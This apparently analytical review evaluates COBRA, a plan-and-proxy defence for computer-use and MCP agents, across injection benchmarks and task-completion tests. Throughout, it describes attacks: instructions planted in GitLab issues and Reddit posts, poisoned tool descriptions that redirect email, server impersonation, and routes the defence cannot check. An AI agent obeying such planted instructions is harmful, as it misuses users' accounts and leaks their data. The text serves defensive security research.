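A fixed plan alone stopped all 51 injection attacks in OS-Harm, a 2025 test of computer-use agents by Thomas Kuntz and colleagues, so Zingrillo and colleagues removed the plan to test the web proxy. They told an ordinary agent running on UI-TARS to obey any instructions on the screen, then gave it the 21 attacks that send unauthorised web requests. All 21 requests went through without the proxy and none with it, while legitimate requests still worked. Restricting an agent to approved domains can therefore contain it even if it obeys every attacker, provided that the attack has to reach an unapproved domain.

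In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in issues on a copy of GitLab and in posts on a copy of Reddit. Five of the 21 attacker goals involve sending data to the attacker's own domain, and COBRA blocked these without a sitemap. Another 14 involve misusing GitLab or Reddit itself, for example by adding a login key to a project when the user only asked for a comment. All 14 succeeded when COBRA could restrict only the domain. None succeeded when COBRA had the sitemaps that Meng and colleagues had prepared, and the agent still completed all the harmless tasks.

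Sitemaps reduced the attack success rate against COBRA's web proxy from 14 in 19 to zero. Most websites don't publish a sitemap, so the rate on those sites today would be closer to 14 in 19.

The 14 successes suggest that this experiment also tested the proxy without relying on the fixed plan, because a plan for posting a comment would not normally include adding a login key. Forcing the attack makes sense with WASP because its attacks are weak. In the original experiments, agents began following the planted instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it takes too much work. A defence tested on such an agent could appear to stop attacks that the agent would have failed to complete anyway.

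WASP's user tasks are also easy. An agent can comment that "we are working on it" without reading the issue that contains the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a harder version, in which the agent must post an urgent reply if the issue mentions critical data loss and a different reply if it doesn't. This makes the agent read the planted text, and it also lets whoever wrote the issue control which branch the agent takes, since a false report of data loss would trigger the urgent reply. COBRA couldn't prevent this attack because it would have to permit both replies.

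### Poisoned tools and false servers

The other two benchmarks test MCP tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. The agent reads the description when it connects to the server, so the poisoned tool never has to run. For example, the attacker might write that outgoing email must pass through a certain address, and the agent might then change the recipient when it uses the genuine email tool.

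MCPTox contains 1,348 cases using tools from 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of valid runs on average across 20 model settings, and in 72.8 per cent on the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. These models are old. Refusals were rare, with the highest rate below 3 per cent, and in most failed attacks the agent didn't recognise a threat.

Zingrillo and colleagues used 1,223 cases and don't explain why they left out the others. In 1,210 of the cases they used, the attack changes which tool the agent calls or what arguments it passes. COBRA blocked all 1,210 of these attacks by comparing the call with the limits of the current branch. Without these checks, all the attacks succeeded. The original study found a much lower success rate, so the team presumably assumed that each description had already misled the agent, as in the tests of the web proxy.

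COBRA completed 79 per cent of the user's tasks in this experiment, compared with 100 per cent without its checks. Most of the loss came from unsuitable or inefficient plans made in advance, rather than from the proxy blocking legitimate calls, so looser limits wouldn't recover much of it.

*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the MCP system, with 17 types of attack on its clients, servers, host applications and connections. Nine fall within COBRA's scope. Five of these involve a server that impersonates an approved one or changes a tool's definition after approval, and the other four change a tool's arguments. COBRA blocked all nine, and the corresponding legitimate calls still worked.

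The excluded attacks include man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone intercepts and alters messages between the agent and a server. These succeeded in all 15 attempts on each of the three products that Yang and colleagues tested. COBRA compares a call with the plan before the call leaves the agent, so it wouldn't detect changes made after that point. The usual remedy is to encrypt and authenticate connections, which works independently of the plan.

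### Values that never appear in the request

COBRA can't reliably enforce a spending limit when the purchase request leaves out the price. ceLLMate's method of reading the total from a known part of the page would help only while the page keeps its structure. On Amazon's checkout page, the method reads the total from the fourth line of a table, so if Amazon added a line for a discount, the check might read a different figure. Meng and colleagues suggest that websites attach permanent labels to elements like the total, which requires the shop's cooperation.

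### Permitted requests with harmful text

The two WASP attacks that COBRA can't block are almost certainly the ones that make the agent post an abusive comment on Reddit. The user has asked the agent to comment on the same post, so the harmless and abusive comments go to the same address in the same field. They differ only in wording, so a rule about addresses and fields can't be used to block the abusive one and allow the other.

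If the planner had written the comment, COBRA could in principle require the request to contain those exact words. This wouldn't work for a reply that depends on what the post says, because the planner hasn't read the post. A language model could review the text before the agent sends it, but that model could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to mislead it too.

### Effects hidden inside a server

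In 13 of the MCPTox cases, the honest and the malicious call use the same tool with the same arguments. For example, a user might ask the agent to back up a file, and the server that offers the backup tool also sends a copy to the server's owner. The agent's call is correct, so the proxy has nothing to block.

COBRA can keep the agent from contacting servers that the user hasn't approved, but it can't tell whether an approved server is honest. Pinning the tool's definition doesn't help, because the server can change what its program does without changing the description. Someone has to inspect the program or restrict what it can reach.

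### Other ways out of the computer

COBRA's proxies don't inspect messages that a desktop email program sends through SMTP, the standard protocol for sending email, or data that a word processor writes directly to the disk. The fixed plan still prevents an attacker from adding a step that sends email, but if the user asked for an email, an attacker might change the recipient.

COBRA still gives some protection in this case, because the Branch Resolution Hub could reject an address from an unauthorised source. But no proxy compares that address with the message the program sends. If a misdirected click selected a different recipient from the address book, the check on the typed address wouldn't reveal it.

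Even some web traffic is hard to check. Many sites use WebSockets, connections that stay open to carry live updates in both directions. Meng and colleagues left WebSockets out of ceLLMate because the messages often have a private format that differs from site to site. Zingrillo and colleagues see the same obstacle in desktop software, which has no common interface that describes what each action does.

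### How many tasks COBRA completes

The team measured usefulness on 361 tasks from *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds 158 MCP tools to OSWorld. Agents can click through an application or call a tool, and human reviewers judged that tools could make 250 of the tasks more efficient. Each agent had up to five attempts at a task, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and the team counted only fully correct results.

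| Model that reads the screen | Ordinary agent | COBRA | Planner in COBRA | Cost of COBRA per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 85 (23.5%) | 133 (36.8%) | GPT-5 | $0.33 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 86 (23.8%) | 117 (32.4%) | GPT-5 | Not reported |
| OpenCUA-32B | 111 (30.7%) | 120 (33.2%) | GPT-5 | $0.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) | Kimi K2.5 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) | Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.63 |

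The first three rows compare a small model working alone with the same model guided by GPT-5. The improvement shows that a strong planner can help a weak agent. It doesn't show that COBRA adds security without reducing performance, because the ordinary agent had no help from GPT-5. In a trial of 20 tasks where the small models had to write their own plans, UI-TARS completed two tasks with COBRA, compared with four as an ordinary agent. OpenCUA-32B completed one with COBRA, compared with six as an ordinary agent.

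The last two rows give a better estimate of how much COBRA reduces task completion, since each uses one model throughout. Sonnet 5 completed 24 per cent fewer tasks under COBRA than as an ordinary agent, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 39 per cent fewer.

COBRA's effect on task completion varies with the application. With COBRA, the number of tasks Sonnet 5 completed fell from 35 to 14 of 47 for spreadsheets, and from 34 to 16 of 93 for tasks that involve several applications. A planner that can't see a spreadsheet has to guess how its columns are arranged, which may explain part of the drop. The number completed rose from 9 to 16 of 26 in the image editor GIMP, and from 14 to 18 of 23 in the code editor VS Code.

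Sonnet 5 can score well above 51.0 per cent on computer tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to the pricier Opus* gives Anthropic's own figure of 81.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified. The tests differ in their tools and set-up, and the 20-step limit probably lowered the score here. A longer limit could widen the gap between an ordinary agent and COBRA, because an ordinary agent can use extra steps to recover from surprises, while COBRA can use them only on routes that its planner foresaw.

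On 86 tasks that both teams tested, with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, COBRA completed 36 and the earlier agent, CaMeL-NOVA, completed 22. The approved tool descriptions may have helped by showing the planner what each application can do. But in the two configurations that the COBRA team analysed, runs that called an MCP tool succeeded only slightly more often (37.2 per cent) than runs that didn't (34.2 per cent). The planner chose when to use tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

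None of the websites in these tasks had an approved sitemap, so COBRA restricted web requests only by domain. The completion figures therefore measure a weaker form of the defence than the one that blocked all 19 attacks in WASP. The harmless cases in STEER-Bench and WASP suggest that stricter limits reduce task completion only slightly, but those cases are simpler than many OSWorld-MCP tasks.

### Combining several plans

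With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA solved 78 tasks on the first attempt and 55 more on later ones. Retrying is less practical on real accounts, which don't reset between attempts. To reduce retries, Zingrillo and colleagues tried *fused planning*, which puts the alternatives into a single plan before the agent starts.

The planner writes five plans for the same request. One prefers MCP tools, one avoids them, one follows the application's usual menus, one first checks whether the task is possible, and one verifies progress after each step. The planner then merges them into one program that tries another route when one fails. The planner still receives no input from the screen, and COBRA adds limits to the merged plan as usual.

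Fused planning raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105 of 361. It solved all 78 of the earlier tasks and 27 of the 55 that had needed more attempts. This is still fewer than the 133 tasks solved with five separate attempts. A merged plan also contains more branches, which gives an attacker more permitted routes to choose from, although each route has its own limits.

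The five plans also make fused planning more expensive. It used about 150,000 planner tokens and cost $0.59 per task, while standard planning with retries used 73,000 tokens and cost $0.33. Dividing by the completion rates gives roughly $2.03 per completed task for fused planning and $0.90 for standard planning. For the extra $1.13 or so, fused planning avoids repeated attempts on the user's real accounts.

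Writing the limits is a small part of the expense. It takes an additional call to the planner, which increased token use by 9 per cent with GPT-5 and UI-TARS, and by 18.7 per cent with Sonnet 5 in both roles. The checks use no language model. The costs for GPT-5 with a small model exclude the computer that runs the small model, even though the small model processes most of the tokens. Sonnet 5 cost $0.29 per task as an ordinary agent and COBRA cost $0.63, but the first figure covers one attempt and the second includes retries, so the difference doesn't show how much more COBRA costs for the same work.
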